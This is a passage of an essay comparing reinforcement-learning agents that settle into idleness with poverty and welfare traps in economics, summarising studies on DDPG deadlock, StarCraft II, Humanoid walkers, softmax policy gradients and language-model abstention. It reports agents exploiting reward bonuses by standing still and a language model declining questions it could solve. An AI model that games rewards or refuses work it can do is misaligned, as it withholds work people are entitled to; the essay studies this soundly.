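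Colas and colleagues then tried a search method that ignores the reward. It first makes a few attempts with random policies and records what each one did, such as how far the car got and how much energy it used. It then picks arbitrary outcomes as targets and modifies whichever stored policy came closest. This method reached the flag after about 3,800 steps on average, or roughly four attempts, often while it was still using random policies. They conclude that the task is simple as long as the reward doesn't mislead the algorithm.

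The comparison probably overstates the harm done by the reward, because the search method also explores differently. It changes the whole policy between attempts, while DDPG with noisy actions keeps roughly the same policy and randomly varies its actions. The difference between 22% and 42% shows that the type of noise matters even when the reward stays the same. Running DDPG without the penalty would have been a cleaner test. Since the trials stopped at 50,000 steps, they don't show that the remaining cars would never have reached the flag.

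Finding the flag early helped the car learn. Noise that started strong and faded worked significantly better than constant noise, and Colas and colleagues attributed this to the car finding the flag more often. The same change made no significant difference by the end of training on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The runner earns reward for speed at every step, so it doesn't need a first success to learn how to improve.

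### A proof that training can lock

The results for the car don't show whether a stuck agent could recover once it had seen enough successes. A DDPG agent can stay stuck even then.

Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) trains two neural networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each action. The actor picks a single action for each situation, and training shifts that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

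Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, tested the method on a very easy task. The agent starts at position 0 and can move up to 0.1 to the left or right at each step. Any move that takes it below 0 earns 1 point and ends the attempt, so a single step to the left is enough. They made 10% of the agent's actions random, which gave every attempt at least a 5% chance of succeeding on its first step. Even so, about 1% of 10,000 runs had not learned to go left after 100,000 training steps. In the failed runs, the agent moved right as fast as it could.

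Random actions kept producing successes in these runs, so there were plenty to learn from. Matheron and colleagues prove that training can reach a point where successes make no difference. Suppose the actor always moves 0.1 to the right, and the critic assigns a value of 1 to any move that ends below 0 and a value of 0 to every other move.

Training corrects the critic by comparing each estimate with the reward received plus a discounted estimate for the actor's next move. The two already match for every move, so the critic has no error to correct. A move that ends below 0 earns 1 and finishes the attempt, which matches the estimate of 1. Any other move earns 0 and leaves the agent at 0 or above, where the actor would move right. The critic's estimate for moving right is also 0, so the total is 0, which matches its estimate for the original move.

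Training adjusts the actor by following the slope of the critic's estimates at the actor's chosen action. The estimates are flat around a move of 0.1 to the right, since a move of 0.09 or 0.08 would also be worth 0. The actor therefore doesn't change.

Neither step of the argument depends on which moves are in the data. Matheron and colleagues checked this by switching the data source to perfect play after 20,000 steps, and the stuck agents stayed stuck.

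Here too, the agent succeeded more often when it found the reward early. It found the reward within the first 50 steps in 63% of runs, and all of these runs succeeded. The success rate was 96% when it found the reward later, and 87% when it hadn't found it in the first 1,600 steps.

A deadlocked agent differs from a household at a stable crossing on the economist's curve. A household that gains a little wealth falls back, but an actor changed to move right at half speed would keep moving at half speed. In terms of the ball on the hill, the agent rests on a flat plain, not at the bottom of a valley. A small push achieves nothing in either case, but on the plain it is not undone.

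The proof is limited as evidence about idle agents because the stuck agent is busy, and no reward or penalty drew it to the right. When Matheron and colleagues removed the reward from the task, the actor still moved quickly to one extreme or the other, as a side effect of training the two networks together. The proof therefore shows that training can get stuck, but not that agents tend to get stuck doing nothing.

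It also assumes a critic with a perfectly sharp edge at 0. Real neural networks smooth that edge, which usually leaves enough slope to guide the actor back. The actor drifted to the right in about half the runs, but only about one in fifty of those runs failed.

Whether the deadlock occurs depends on the learning method. Matheron and colleagues changed DDPG so that it sampled 100 actions and moved the actor toward the one with the highest estimated value, and the success rate quickly reached 100%. Soft Actor-Critic, which keeps some randomness in the policy, solved the task immediately. TD3, a refinement of DDPG that fixes a different fault, updates its actor the same way DDPG does, so it should be open to the same failure.

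### Passive players in StarCraft II

Agents showed a more familiar kind of idleness in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players mine resources, build an army and try to destroy each other's bases. In their paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the full game against the easiest built-in opponent, but none learned to win a single game.

What they did instead depended on the reward. Some agents received 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The most successful of these learned to lift its buildings into the air and keep them out of the enemy's reach until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. Others received the game's running score, which rises as a player mines. Most of these "converged to simply preserving the initial mining process" and built nothing more.

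A smaller task from the same paper shows why leaving things alone was attractive. The agent starts with a limited base and earns reward for the resources it collects in a fixed time.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 12 |
| Two of the three trained networks | about 3,350 |
| The best trained network | 3,978 |
| Novice human | 6,880 |
| Professional human | 7,566 |

Only the best network learned to raise its income by producing more workers. The other two probably did little more than let the original workers keep mining. Random actions scored almost nothing, presumably because they kept pulling the workers away from mining. Clumsy effort therefore earned far less than doing nothing, which earned about half as much as a novice who knew what to do. In the worked model, the idle payoff also falls between what a beginner earns and what an expert earns.

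This is good evidence that agents settle into passivity with scores well below the best available, but it doesn't show that they were trapped. Each agent trained for 600 million steps, and Vinyals and colleagues did not test whether training longer or starting with more skill would have changed the outcome. The best network differed from the others in design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

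### Old agents and small tasks

A sceptic could reply that these agents date from 2017 to 2019 and are weak by current standards. Some of the results are indeed out of date. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league in StarCraft II, so passive play is no longer a problem in that game.

However, AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games and only then improved through reinforcement learning, by playing against versions of itself. If there was a threshold, imitation may have taken AlphaStar past it before reinforcement learning began. That doesn't prove there was one, because imitation would also have saved time if learning from scratch were merely slow.

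Language models get a similar head start by learning from text before any training by reward. Their first attempts are often already good, which should make idling less common. Idling still happens, as with the language model that learned to decline questions it could still solve. That case and the case of the bidding agents that almost stopped winning auctions both date from 2026, so recent methods can produce idling too.

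The objection about size is harder to answer. Matheron and colleagues also compared the original DDPG with their modified version on two larger tasks, a simulated arm reaching for a target and the two-legged runner. They made the rewards rare in both. The modified version did better on both tasks, which suggests that the deadlock occurs there too. But DDPG has other known faults that could explain part of the gap, and the researchers could not separate the causes.

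On the small task, a plot of the critic's estimates for a stuck agent showed that the high values near the reward had not spread to the rest of the graph. This plot was possible because the task has only one position and one action. Nobody can draw it for an agent whose observations contain thousands of numbers.

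## The view that doing nothing passes, though slowly

Economists who doubt that poverty traps are common still accept that poverty can last for decades. In their view, many poor people are escaping poverty, but so slowly, and with so many setbacks, that they are still poor when surveyed. Similarly, learning theorists have proved that one common training method always reaches the best policy in simple settings, although it may take millions of updates.

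### Slow growth toward one level

Solow's growth model has a single stable level of capital, but it can have several if saving depends on income, as in Bose's example. Bandiera and colleagues point out that Solow's 1956 paper already contained this exception.

Even then, a trap does not always follow. *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (Kraay and McKenzie, 2014) draws two versions of the model that differ only in the level of capital at which people start to save more. An invented example shows how much that level matters. Suppose output is the square root of capital, 10% of capital wears out each year, and people save 10% of output while they are poor and 20% once they are richer.

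If saving rises when capital reaches 2, an economy that starts with capital of 0.5 grows to 1 and stops there, in a trap. If saving rises when capital reaches 0.8, the same economy passes that point after about 20 years and keeps growing toward 4, reaching 3 after about 49 years, so it has no trap. The two economies follow the same path for the first 20 years, so data from those years could not show which one was trapped.

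Kraay and McKenzie cite research comparing saving rates across countries. Saving rises with income, but the rise begins at such low incomes that the real world looks more like the second version.

### The case that traps are rare

If many countries were trapped, the poorest should have stagnated. Kraay and McKenzie checked this for 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. Income per person grew by an average of 2.2% a year in the poorest fifth of countries, compared with 1.9% across all 110. Burundi, Haiti and Nicaragua were exceptions, ending the period about as poor as they began it.

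Growth at that rate should also carry countries over a threshold, if there is one. The median country in the poorest fifth had an income of roughly $540 per person in 1960. Growing at 2.2% a year, that country would take 45 years to reach $1,480, the income of the richest country in the next fifth. Nicaragua was seven times richer than Burundi in 1960. If both were stuck because they were too poor to save, the income needed to survive would have to be seven times higher in Nicaragua.

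Some traps could exist despite these averages. Growth rates varied about three times as much among the poorest countries as among the richest, and a growing country can contain households stuck in poverty.

For households, Kraay and McKenzie mainly argue against the mechanisms proposed to explain poverty traps. Food is too cheap for most people to be in a nutrition trap. One study they cite found that the calories for a day's activity in rural Maharashtra, India, cost less than 5% of a day's wage. An investment that can't be made in small steps creates a trap only if people have few alternatives. Among 2,200 small businesses in Sri Lankan towns, 10% had started with $100 or less and 23% with $500 or less, with a wide spread above that. When people can choose among businesses of many sizes, someone who can't borrow can start small, reinvest and grow in small steps. Small businesses also often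 earn high returns. In a Sri Lankan experiment, returns were about 5% a month, although they were close to zero for women.

Kraay and McKenzie conclude that traps are rare and mostly limited to remote or otherwise disadvantaged areas. Their clearest example is cattle herding in dry parts of Ethiopia and Kenya, where families have no other way to earn a living and a small herd can't make the seasonal journey to better pasture. Balboni and colleagues later published the Bangladesh experiment, in which they found a threshold.

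The argument about small steps also applies to agents. The car in the valley is in the same position as the herder, but if it also earned points for each metre it climbed, it could improve a little at a time, as the small businesses do.

Household surveys also show many households falling below the poverty line and many others rising above it. Bandiera and colleagues describe research that found this in China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, which together account for 70% of the fall in global poverty since 1990. This is weaker evidence against traps than it looks, because a poverty line is not a threshold on a transition curve. A household whose income swings between $2.50 and $3.50 a day keeps crossing a $3 line without getting richer on average.

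### Measuring the time to escape

In *Poverty traps are rare, but trappedness isn't*, Mengesha, Brouw and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how long people take to leave poverty instead of asking whether traps exist. They call the expected escape time "trappedness". Using about twenty years of surveys from 27 European countries, they sorted households into groups by income, health and education. They then estimated the chance of moving from each group to every other in a year and used those chances to calculate the average escape time. In the Netherlands, escaping the lowest group took an average of 3.2 years before the Covid-19 pandemic and 3.6 years during it.

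Countries with nearly the same poverty rate differed in escape time by up to a factor of four. For example, if 2% of the people who aren't poor become poor each year and 8% of the poor escape, the poverty rate settles at 20% and an escape takes 12.5 years on average. If 8% become poor and 32% escape, the rate is still 20%, but an escape takes about 3 years.

This is useful, but it doesn't settle the argument about traps. The method assumes that a household's chance of leaving depends only on its present group, not on how long it has been there. Mengesha and colleagues also add a small amount of noise to the estimates so that every group can be reached from every other. This makes every escape time finite, so a permanent trap could appear only as a very long escape time. They acknowledge that their method can't be used to distinguish a self-reinforcing trap from slow movement.

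### A proof that training reaches the best policy

The strongest support for this view is mathematical. Many agents store a score for each action and choose actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to the score. This formula, called the softmax, never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training with a softmax eventually reaches the best policy. Mei, Xiao and colleagues worked out how fast in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020).

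For an agent that makes a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between its average reward and the best possible one after t updates is at most

1/(c²t)

Here c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If an agent starts with three equally likely actions, the best action never becomes less likely than it was at the start, so c is 1/3. The gap is then at most 9/t, which is 0.1 after 90 updates. If the probability of the best action falls as low as 1%, the bound is 10,000/t, which guarantees nothing for the first 10,000 updates.

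The proof works because the best action always earns more than the average, so its score keeps rising. Learning therefore can't end at a policy that idles almost all the time if another action earns more than idling.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, two of which matter a lot for idle agents. One is that each update uses the exact average reward of every action. A real agent instead learns from its own attempts. If it tries a task once in 10,000 chances, it usually waits about that long for any evidence about trying, and bad luck can then mislead it, as in the hot stove effect. Mei and colleagues left this case for later work.

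The other assumption is that training starts some attempts in every situation. For the car in the valley, this would mean starting some attempts halfway up the hill and others beside the flag. An agent that regularly started partway through the task would get practice whatever it chose when starting from the beginning, so this assumption removes much of the feedback that created the trap in the worked model. Mei and colleagues show that training can settle on a worse policy if the agent never visits some situations.

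The theorem also requires a separate score for each action in each situation, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all situations. It doesn't apply to DDPG, the method that Matheron and colleagues showed can get stuck, because DDPG picks a single action and has no softmax.

### How a good action can first become less likely

The same paper includes an example in which the best action loses ground for a long time before it wins. The agent has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which can be thought of as doing the task well, idling and doing the task badly. It initially chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%.

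Its average reward at the start is 0.149. Each action's score changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

- doing the task well: 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085
- idling: 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376
- doing the task badly: 0.94 × (−0.049) = −0.0461

The score for idling therefore rises more than four times as fast as the score for doing the task well, although idling brings less reward. Its score rises because idling brings more than the average reward, which the clumsy attempts keep low, and because the agent already idles more often than it succeeds.

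With the paper's step size of 0.4, the probability of doing the task well rises to about 3% in the first 40 updates, as the agent shifts from the clumsy action to the two better ones. It then falls to about 0.4% by roughly the 2,000th update, while the agent idles almost all the time. The decline ends when the agent does the task well about four times as often as badly, because clumsy attempts are then too rare to make idling look good. Mei and colleagues report that the agent needs more than 7,000 updates to escape.

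They also ran the example with the first two probabilities swapped, so that the agent started by doing the task well 5% of the time and idling 1%. It came close to the best policy within 100 updates. Both agents eventually reach the same policy, so neither is trapped under the narrow definition, but the agent that started out idling more takes at least 70 times as long.

### Metastable states

Idling in this example is metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but not forever. How long it lasts depends on how unlikely the best action has become.

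Once the agent no longer makes clumsy attempts, it either idles or does the task well. If x is the small probability of doing the task well, and g is the gap between the rewards for the two, x grows at a rate of about 2gx². The number of updates before the agent does the task well half the time is then roughly 1/(2gx) divided by the step size, where x is the starting probability. The table gives the number of updates at a step size of 0.4.

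| Probability of doing the task well at the start | Updates needed if the gap is 0.1 | Updates needed if the gap is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 13,500 |
| 0.1% | 12,700 | 127,000 |
| 0.01% | 125,000 | 1.25 million |

Making the best action ten times rarer makes the wait about ten times longer. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, also from 2020, Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that for some starting points, the escape time is at least a constant divided by the product of the gap and the best action's starting probability. They called the states that hold the agent back "gravity wells". Escape can also be slow from randomly chosen starting points. In their test with six actions and random rewards, some of the 20 runs had still not settled on the best action after 30,000 updates.

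With a smaller gap, the agent also loses less on each update while it waits. The two effects cancel out, so an agent that starts from 0.1% loses about 1,250 points in total before it recovers, whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.01.

The longest wait in the earlier paper by Mei and colleagues was in an example with five actions, where the agent stayed near a poor choice for about 8 million updates. With a gap of 0.1 and only two actions left, a wait that long would correspond to a starting probability of about one in 640,000.

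A bonus for varied behaviour made the escape much faster, but it also slightly changes the target the agent aims for. With the bonus strength used in that test, the agent with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 would end up doing the task well 62% of the time and idling 37% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest training with the bonus first and switching it off later, by which time the best action is already the most likely one.

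### Delays that build on each other

A bad starting point caused the delay in these examples, but starting with all actions equally likely doesn't always prevent one. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for an agent that makes a series of choices. In the paper's task, the agent has at most three actions in each situation, receives exact gradients, and starts its attempts evenly across all situations. Training can still take a number of updates that grows faster than exponentially with how far ahead the rewards lie.

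The main part of the task is a chain of situations in which the value of a choice depends on what the agent does later. If the agent still chooses badly in the later situations, a good early action leads to a poor result, so training makes that action less likely. By the time the agent has learned the later steps, the good early action has become rare and takes a long time to become common again. This also delays learning in the even earlier situations that depend on it.

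In the proof, if a situation takes T updates to learn, the situation two places later in the order of learning takes at least about T^1.5. Ignoring constants, if one situation takes 1,000 updates, the situations two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

This is a worst case. Li and colleagues designed the task to be hard, with many extra situations attached to the chain, and the proof doesn't establish how often ordinary tasks behave this way. But it does show that the claim "the agent will eventually learn" can be true and still useless.

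Li and colleagues contrast this with the natural policy gradient, which avoids the explosion because the time it needs doesn't depend on the number of situations. In the worked model, however, this was the method that made the low-skill agent stop for good. When rewards are exact for every action and attempts start from every situation, a fast method soon finds the better action, which can shorten a metastable state. When trying is rewarded only after practice, a fast method can make the agent stop before it has practised enough, which creates a permanent trap.

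### An update that ignores clumsy attempts

In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) call the gravity well "self-trapping" and trace it to actions that are worse than the one the agent currently favours. These worse actions lower the average reward, which makes the favoured action look good by comparison, and its high probability then magnifies its gain.

The Delightful Policy Gradient gives each action a weight before adding up the update. The weight depends on the action's reward relative to the average, multiplied by its surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability). A rare action gets a high weight if its result is good and a weight close to zero if its result is bad. The simplest version drops every action that earns less than the average from the update.

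If the agent with the same three rewards now idles 95% of the time, does the task well 2% of the time and badly 3% of the time, its average reward is 0.878.

| Action | Reward minus average | Change in score, ordinary update | Change in score, simplest new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task well | +0.122 | +0.0024 | +0.0020 |
| Idling | +0.022 | +0.0209 | −0.0013 |
| Doing the task badly | −0.778 | −0.0233 | −0.0007 |

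Under the ordinary update, idling gains almost nine times as much as doing the task well. The new version reverses this because the clumsy attempts no longer add to the update, and it subtracts the remaining total gain from each action in proportion to that action's probability. Idling is by far the most probable action, so it loses the most.

Mei and Osband prove that, near a poor policy and as long as the best action isn't too rare, the time to escape is at most

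(4K / gε) × ln(probability of the favourite / probability of the best action)

where K is the number of actions, g is the gap in reward between the best action and the favourite, and ε is the probability of choosing anything other than the favourite. They describe this as an exponential improvement, since the ratio of probabilities appears only inside a logarithm. For deeply idle agents, that is too generous. The formula also divides by ε, so the limit still grows about tenfold when everything other than idling becomes ten times rarer.

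The gain also disappears when only two actions are left. With no clumsy action to ignore, the simplest version raises the probability of a rare good action at almost the same rate as the ordinary update. The method can keep an agent from becoming idle, but it doesn't help one that has already stopped making clumsy attempts.

Mei and Osband also tested the method on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They first trained the network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it by reward for 10,000 steps. The longer the network had learned the wrong answer, the higher its final error was with the ordinary update, but the error stayed about the same with the new update. Each result averages 100 runs. The network shares its settings across all images, so the benefit isn't limited to the simple cases in the proofs.

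Sharing can also make the method fail. In one counterexample, an agent faces one of two situations with equal chance and acts with the same probability, p, in both. Acting earns 10 points in one situation and loses 100 in the other, and not acting earns 0. On average, acting loses 45 points, so the agent should never act. With the ordinary policy gradient, the agent learns this. The new versions, which help agents out of idleness, keep it acting some of the time. The simplest one settles at p = 1/11 and loses about 4 points per attempt, because its update includes the gain of 10 but leaves out the loss of 100. The standard version settles near p = 0.116.

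### When a temporary state might as well be permanent

If a researcher can run only 100,000 updates, an idle state that lasts 8 million looks the same as a permanent one. Someone who favours the trap view can reasonably say that the distinction no longer matters. The distinction also matters little to a poor person if escaping poverty takes longer than a working life. Kraay and McKenzie limit their conclusion to poverty that lasts for years, and take no position on development over centuries.

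Defenders of the slow view can answer that an agent keeps a small gain from help in a metastable state but loses it in a trap. In the table, doubling the probability of doing the task well from 0.1% to 0.2% cuts the wait from 12,700 updates to about 6,400. The trapped agent in the worked model slid back to a skill of 0.17 after someone pushed it to 0.301.

This means researchers with a limited budget can give the agent a small push and see whether it keeps the gain, without waiting for it to escape. But this test can mislead early in training. During the first 2,000 updates of the three-action example, clumsy attempts are still pulling the agent toward idling, so a small gain would shrink even though the state is temporary.

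The reply is convincing about the cause, because it identifies an observable difference, but it doesn't shorten the wait. In practice, an escape time has to be compared with the time available, and that limit is more flexible for agents than for people because a developer can pay for a longer run. The 7-billion-parameter language model that declined every question until late in its training would have looked permanently stuck if the run had ended earlier.

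## The view that doing nothing is what the rewards ask for

Sometimes an idle agent would not earn more reward by acting, contrary to the assumption behind both the trap view and the slow view. The agent in the climate simulation, for example, idled because every other option earned less reward. Its training had worked, and anyone who wanted a more active agent needed to change the reward.

If idling earns the most reward in the agent's circumstances, making it what game theorists call a best reply, training leads back to idling from every starting point and there is no threshold to cross. Extra skill or forced practice has only a temporary effect, and longer training has no effect. Only changing the rewards will help. This explanation is simpler than the other two because it requires neither feedback between skill and practice nor a weakness in the learning method. A designer who overlooks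 it could spend months trying to improve exploration when the agent has already found the highest-scoring behaviour.

### Poverty with one stable level

The household counterpart is the single low state described earlier, in which a one-off gift is eventually lost, though the loss can be slow. If output is the square root of capital and 10% of capital wears out each year, as in the earlier example, but people save 10% of output however rich they are, capital settles at 1.

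Suppose a charity gives a household 2 extra units of capital, raising its capital to 3. In the first year the household saves 0.17 units and loses 0.30 to wear. Half of the gift is gone after 11 years, and the rest slowly disappears. To keep the household at 3, the charity would have to add about 0.13 units every year. If the household instead saved 20% of its output, its capital would rise to 4 without any gift.

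Nearly three quarters of the gift remains after five years, so a researcher who stopped measuring then could mistake a fading gain for a lasting one.

Poor soil, distance from markets or barriers such as caste could all keep the single level low. But nobody in this example chooses between working and idling. The welfare trap is a closer parallel for that choice.

### Benefits that shrink as earnings rise

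Many governments pay means-tested benefits, which they reduce as the recipient's income rises. In a welfare trap, these reductions, together with taxes and the costs of going to work, leave people with little or no gain from taking a job.

In an invented example, a person with no earnings receives $200 a week in benefits. Work pays $10 an hour. The government cuts the benefit by 75 cents for each dollar earned and taxes earnings at 10%. Travel to work costs $20 a week.

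| Hours worked | Earnings | Benefit | Tax and travel | Money left | Gain per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $200 | $0 | $200 | – |
| 10 | $100 | $125 | $30 | $195 | −$0.50 |
| 20 | $200 | $50 | $40 | $210 | $0.50 |
| 40 | $400 | $0 | $60 | $340 | $3.50 |

A part-time job of 10 hours leaves this person $5 worse off. If they value their time at $5 an hour, they won't take a full-time job either. A one-off gift of $1,000 raises the money left in every row by the same amount, so it doesn't make work more worthwhile.

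If the government reduced the benefit by only 25 cents per dollar earned, full-time work would leave the person with $440, a gain of $6 an hour. But the benefit would run out at weekly earnings of $800 instead of about $267. The programme would cost more, and people who earn between those amounts would keep less of each extra dollar than before, which would give some of them a reason to work less.

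The welfare trap in this example has only one stable state, because the person faces the same choice whatever they did last year, so it is not a poverty trap in the narrow sense. If work builds skill, there can be two stable states. Suppose several years of experience raise the wage to $20 an hour. Full-time work then leaves the person with $700 a week, a gain of $12.50 for each hour worked, and an experienced worker stays in the job while an inexperienced one stays out. The worked model behaved the same way at intermediate idle payoffs.

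### How strongly people respond

Typical losses are smaller than in the example. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that in 2016 the median worker earning less than half the poverty line lost 14 cents of an extra dollar earned, while the median worker just above the poverty line lost 34 cents. Workers lose more when several benefits shrink at once.

Experiments suggest that people respond to such losses, though often modestly. Between 1968 and 1982, four US experiments guaranteed families a minimum income and reduced the payment as they earned more. The economist Philip Robins compared the results in 1985 and found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three. Most people kept working even though they could get much more money than before without working.

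Economists disagree more about what happens when work itself pays better. The US Earned Income Tax Credit tops up the earnings of low-paid workers, mainly parents. Nada Eissa and Jeffrey Liebman found in 1996 that an expansion of the credit had raised the share of single mothers in the labour force by up to 2.8 percentage points, compared with single women without children. For years, many economists considered it proven that the credit brings people into work. Henrik Kleven later re-examined all of its expansions and found a clear rise in employment only after the one in 1993, which coincided with stricter welfare rules and an economic boom. Other economists have defended the original finding.

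The Self-Sufficiency Project, a Canadian experiment from the 1990s, comes closest to a test of this section's view. It offered single parents on long-term welfare a generous subsidy for up to three years if they found full-time work within a year. In a 2005 analysis, David Card and Dean Hyslop found that the effect on welfare receipt peaked after 15 months and then faded fairly quickly. The extra work had no lasting effect on wages and little or no lasting effect on whether people received welfare.

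We would expect this if payoffs decide behaviour. People worked more while work paid more, and the experience they gained did not carry them over a threshold. The result also gives the slow view some support, because many parents in the comparison group left welfare without the subsidy, which helped close the gap.

People also work for company, routine and respect, which may be why large changes in pay can have small effects on how much they work. An agent has no such motives, so if idling earns it the most reward, nothing else will keep it working. The payoff view should therefore fit agents better than people.

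### A humanoid that earns points for staying upright

Simulated walking is a well-documented case in which the rewards alone seem to explain why an agent does nothing. In the task Humanoid, an agent controls a jointed body and earns points for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. It also earns 5 points for every time step on which it has not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 5,000 points.

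Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained agents by a simple method that makes a random change to all of a policy's settings, tries both that change and its opposite, and shifts the policy toward whichever scored better. With the bonus in place, the method found policies that made the simulated bodies stand still for the full 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues explain that to discover walking, an agent has to try policies that fall early, which the bonus discourages.

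Suppose a clumsy walker earns 1 point per step for moving and falls after 200 steps, which ends the attempt.

| Behaviour | Score with the bonus | Score without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still for 1,000 steps | about 5,000 | about 0 |
| Walking clumsily and falling after 200 steps | 1,200 | 200 |
| Walking well for 1,000 steps | 11,500 | 6,500 |

With the bonus, the first attempts at walking lose 3,800 points compared with standing. Without it, they gain 200.

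Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when they scored the finished policies. Their best walkers averaged more than 11,500 points. The bonus can't exceed 5,000, so at least 6,500 of those points must have come from walking. Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (*ClipUp*, 2020) had the same problem with agents standing still when they used a related search method. They also removed the bonus, and their agents scored over 6,000.

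The bonus had also made it hard to judge progress. Other researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success on this task. A humanoid that never takes a step easily passes 2,500 and comes close to 5,280. Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead.

### Standing was not the best reply

Under the original reward, a humanoid that walks well earns more than twice as many points as one that stands still. Standing still was therefore never the best strategy, so the payoff view fails even in the case that seemed to fit it best. It also fails for the car in the valley, which earns 0 points for not moving and far more for reaching the flag quickly.

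A defender could answer that standing was the best the agent could do at the time. This is true in the sense that every small change to a policy of standing lowered the agent's score. But the policies an agent can reach depend on where it starts, so a defender who answers this way gives up the claim that all starting points lead to idling, and is instead describing a trap, or at least a long delay.

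Removing the bonus helped, as the payoff view predicts. The trap view also predicts this, because reducing the payoff for idling can remove a threshold. Distinguishing the two views requires pushing the agent out of idling without changing the payoffs.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker whose policy set target angles for its joints. A single fixed set of angles kept the walker upright and earned the bonus, so training tended to settle on standing. To avoid this, they first trained it from a wider range of starting poses for 180,000 steps, presumably because a fixed set of angles can't steady a body that starts off balance. Once the walker had learned a basic gait, they returned it to the original task, where standing earned as much as before. They intended this as a practical remedy, not a test for a threshold, but it would have been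 pointless if the rewards would have led training back to standing whatever policy it started from.

Reda and colleagues also used TD3 to train the walker ten times at each of three bonus levels. They left the bonus out when they measured the results.

- At 0, the walker rarely discovered a basic gait. They link values that are too small to falling forward, which earns some points for speed before the attempt ends.
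- At 1, the default, it did much better than at the other two levels.
- At 5, it balanced but never stepped forward.

Removing the bonus helped in one study and hurt in the other, probably in large part because the learning methods differed. TD3 adds random noise to each action during training, which keeps the body moving and makes it likely to fall, so it can learn from a reward for staying up. The search method that Mania and colleagues used adds no such noise within an attempt, so a policy can stand still without being disturbed. They suspect that the task's designers added the bonus to help noisy policies. The bodies and simulators also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the learning method. But because the bonus's effect depends so much on that method, it is hard to say that the reward itself favors standing still.

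Better payoffs don't guarantee success either. Mania and colleagues repeated their training from 100 random starting points with the bonus removed. On most tasks about 70% of the runs succeeded, but on a two-legged walker only 20% did. Some of the failed runs only needed more training, while others had settled on poor ways of moving.

### Paying a model to decline

Designers of language models sometimes want to reward the idle option, which here means declining to answer. A model that always answers will sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring encourages this. Nine of the ten popular tests it examines mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Since a guess might gain a point and a wrong answer loses nothing, declining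 is never the best reply under such a rule.

The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and declining earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − L(1 − p)

from answering. This is above 0 only when p is above L/(1 + L), a rule that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* credits to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. With a penalty of 1, a rational agent answers when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 4.5, it needs to be more than 82% sure. Training under this rule does not always produce the rational behaviour, and can instead lead a model to decline everything.

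For example, a model might face 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 and a 30% chance on each of the other 40.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 60 | Declines all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 38 | 54 | 0 |
| 4.5 | −70.5 | 43.5 | 0 |

At a penalty of 4.5, declining everything is far better than answering everything, but declining selectively is better still. A model that compared only the two extremes would decline everything.

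Current models can be in that position. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and stated the scoring rule in each question. With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four ended with negative scores, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them with a score of zero. A model that answered only the questions it knew would have done better still.

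The same paper shows why developers have been slow to reward declining. In one test, a model answered each question twice and declined if the answers did not match. When the questions did not mention the scoring rule, this cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the same change raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

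A penalty for errors is equivalent to a reward for declining. Adding the penalty, L, to all three scores and dividing by 1 + L turns them into 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and L/(1 + L) for declining. A penalty of 4.5 therefore gives the same incentive as a reward of 0.82 points for every question the model declines.

The right reward depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym usually does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They propose stating the penalty for errors in each test question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They acknowledge that people rarely state such a penalty in ordinary use, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

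Designers can also vary the reward for declining with the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) starts with a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% on every question. It then has the model attempt each question several times, and gives 1 for declining if every attempt failed and −1 if every attempt succeeded. At a success rate of 50% the reward for declining is still 0, so the threshold doesn't move, but the incentives to decline below it and answer above it get stronger. Unlike a means-tested benefit, this reward shrinks when the model becomes able to answer, even if it still declines, so declining a question becomes less attractive as the model gets better at it.

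### When declining is worth the lost answers

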